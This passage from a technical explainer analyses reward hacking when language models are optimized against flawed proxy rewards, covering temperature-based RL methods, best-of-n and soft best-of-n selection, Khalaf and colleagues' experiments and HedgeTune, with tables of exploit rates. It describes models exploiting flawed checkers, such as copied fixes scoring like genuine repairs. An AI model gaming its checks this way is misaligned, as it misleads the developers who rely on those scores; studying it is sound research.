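Most other experiments on rollout temperature measure only success at the task. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a higher temperature early in training earned less reward at first than τ = 0.6 but later overtook it. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the rollouts for each prompt into a low-temperature group and a high-temperature group, and uses the difference in average reward to estimate the benefit of exploring. Only the high-temperature rollouts update the policy. With a reliable checker, this method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on six math benchmarks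 to 70.2%, compared with 68.6% for the next best method. If the checker were flawed and high-temperature rollouts exploited it, the method would count their extra reward as a benefit of exploring and give them extra credit.

### Picking among several answers

Softness can also enter after sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a reference model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing n optimizes the proxy harder without any training. With the good reference from the thousand-answer example, the results are:

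| n | Honest | Exploit | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| 9 | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | under 0.1% |

A few candidates are enough to avoid useless answers. Beyond that, each candidate mainly adds another chance for the exploit to appear and be selected.

Soft best-of-n, described earlier, picks one candidate at random with weights exp(λ · proxy reward), and it approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. With 1,000 candidates, using λ ≈ 3.1 instead of ordinary best-of-n raises the honest share from 37% to 92%, because one exploit can no longer outweigh about 500 honest answers. In this example, ordinary best-of-n with only nine candidates does even better.

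Khalaf and colleagues tested both methods on language models. In their experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. The fall was worse when the proxy was wrong about more of the top-scoring answers.

In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used proxies whose errors were not designed in advance. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and an established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true reward. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's comparisons, sometimes with 25% label noise, and used them to score the answers to 800 of the prompts. Where best-of-n led to reward hacking, a suitable λ kept the true reward at its peak even when n was large.

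They also state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, which would make the best n easy to find, but the theorem is false for some bounded rewards. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers are useless, the next 49% are honest, the next 0.99% are exploits and the top 0.01% are honest again. The chance of an honest answer is then 49% at n = 1, 92% at n = 5, about 5% at n = 460 and nearly 100% at n = 100,000. True reward is guaranteed to have a single peak as n increases if it rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, but a developer can't assume that in advance.

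HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the n or λ at which optimizing the proxy harder stops raising the true score. It needs this calibration only once, and they suggest getting the true scores from an AI judge or a larger, more expensive reward model. If that source shares the proxy's blind spot, or if the sample happens to contain no exploits, the resulting setting would optimize the proxy too hard.

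They also propose choosing n at random by adding one to a draw from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores are spread evenly, the resulting policy is within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty. A developer could use this to try different penalty strengths without training a model for each.

Both selection methods depend on the reference model that writes the candidates. If an exploit has the highest score, selection with any positive λ chooses it at least as often as the reference model writes it, so a model that exploits 98% of the time will do so at least that often after selection. If the tests give a copied fix and a genuine repair the same score, selection keeps the two in the same ratio as the reference model, as a KL penalty does.
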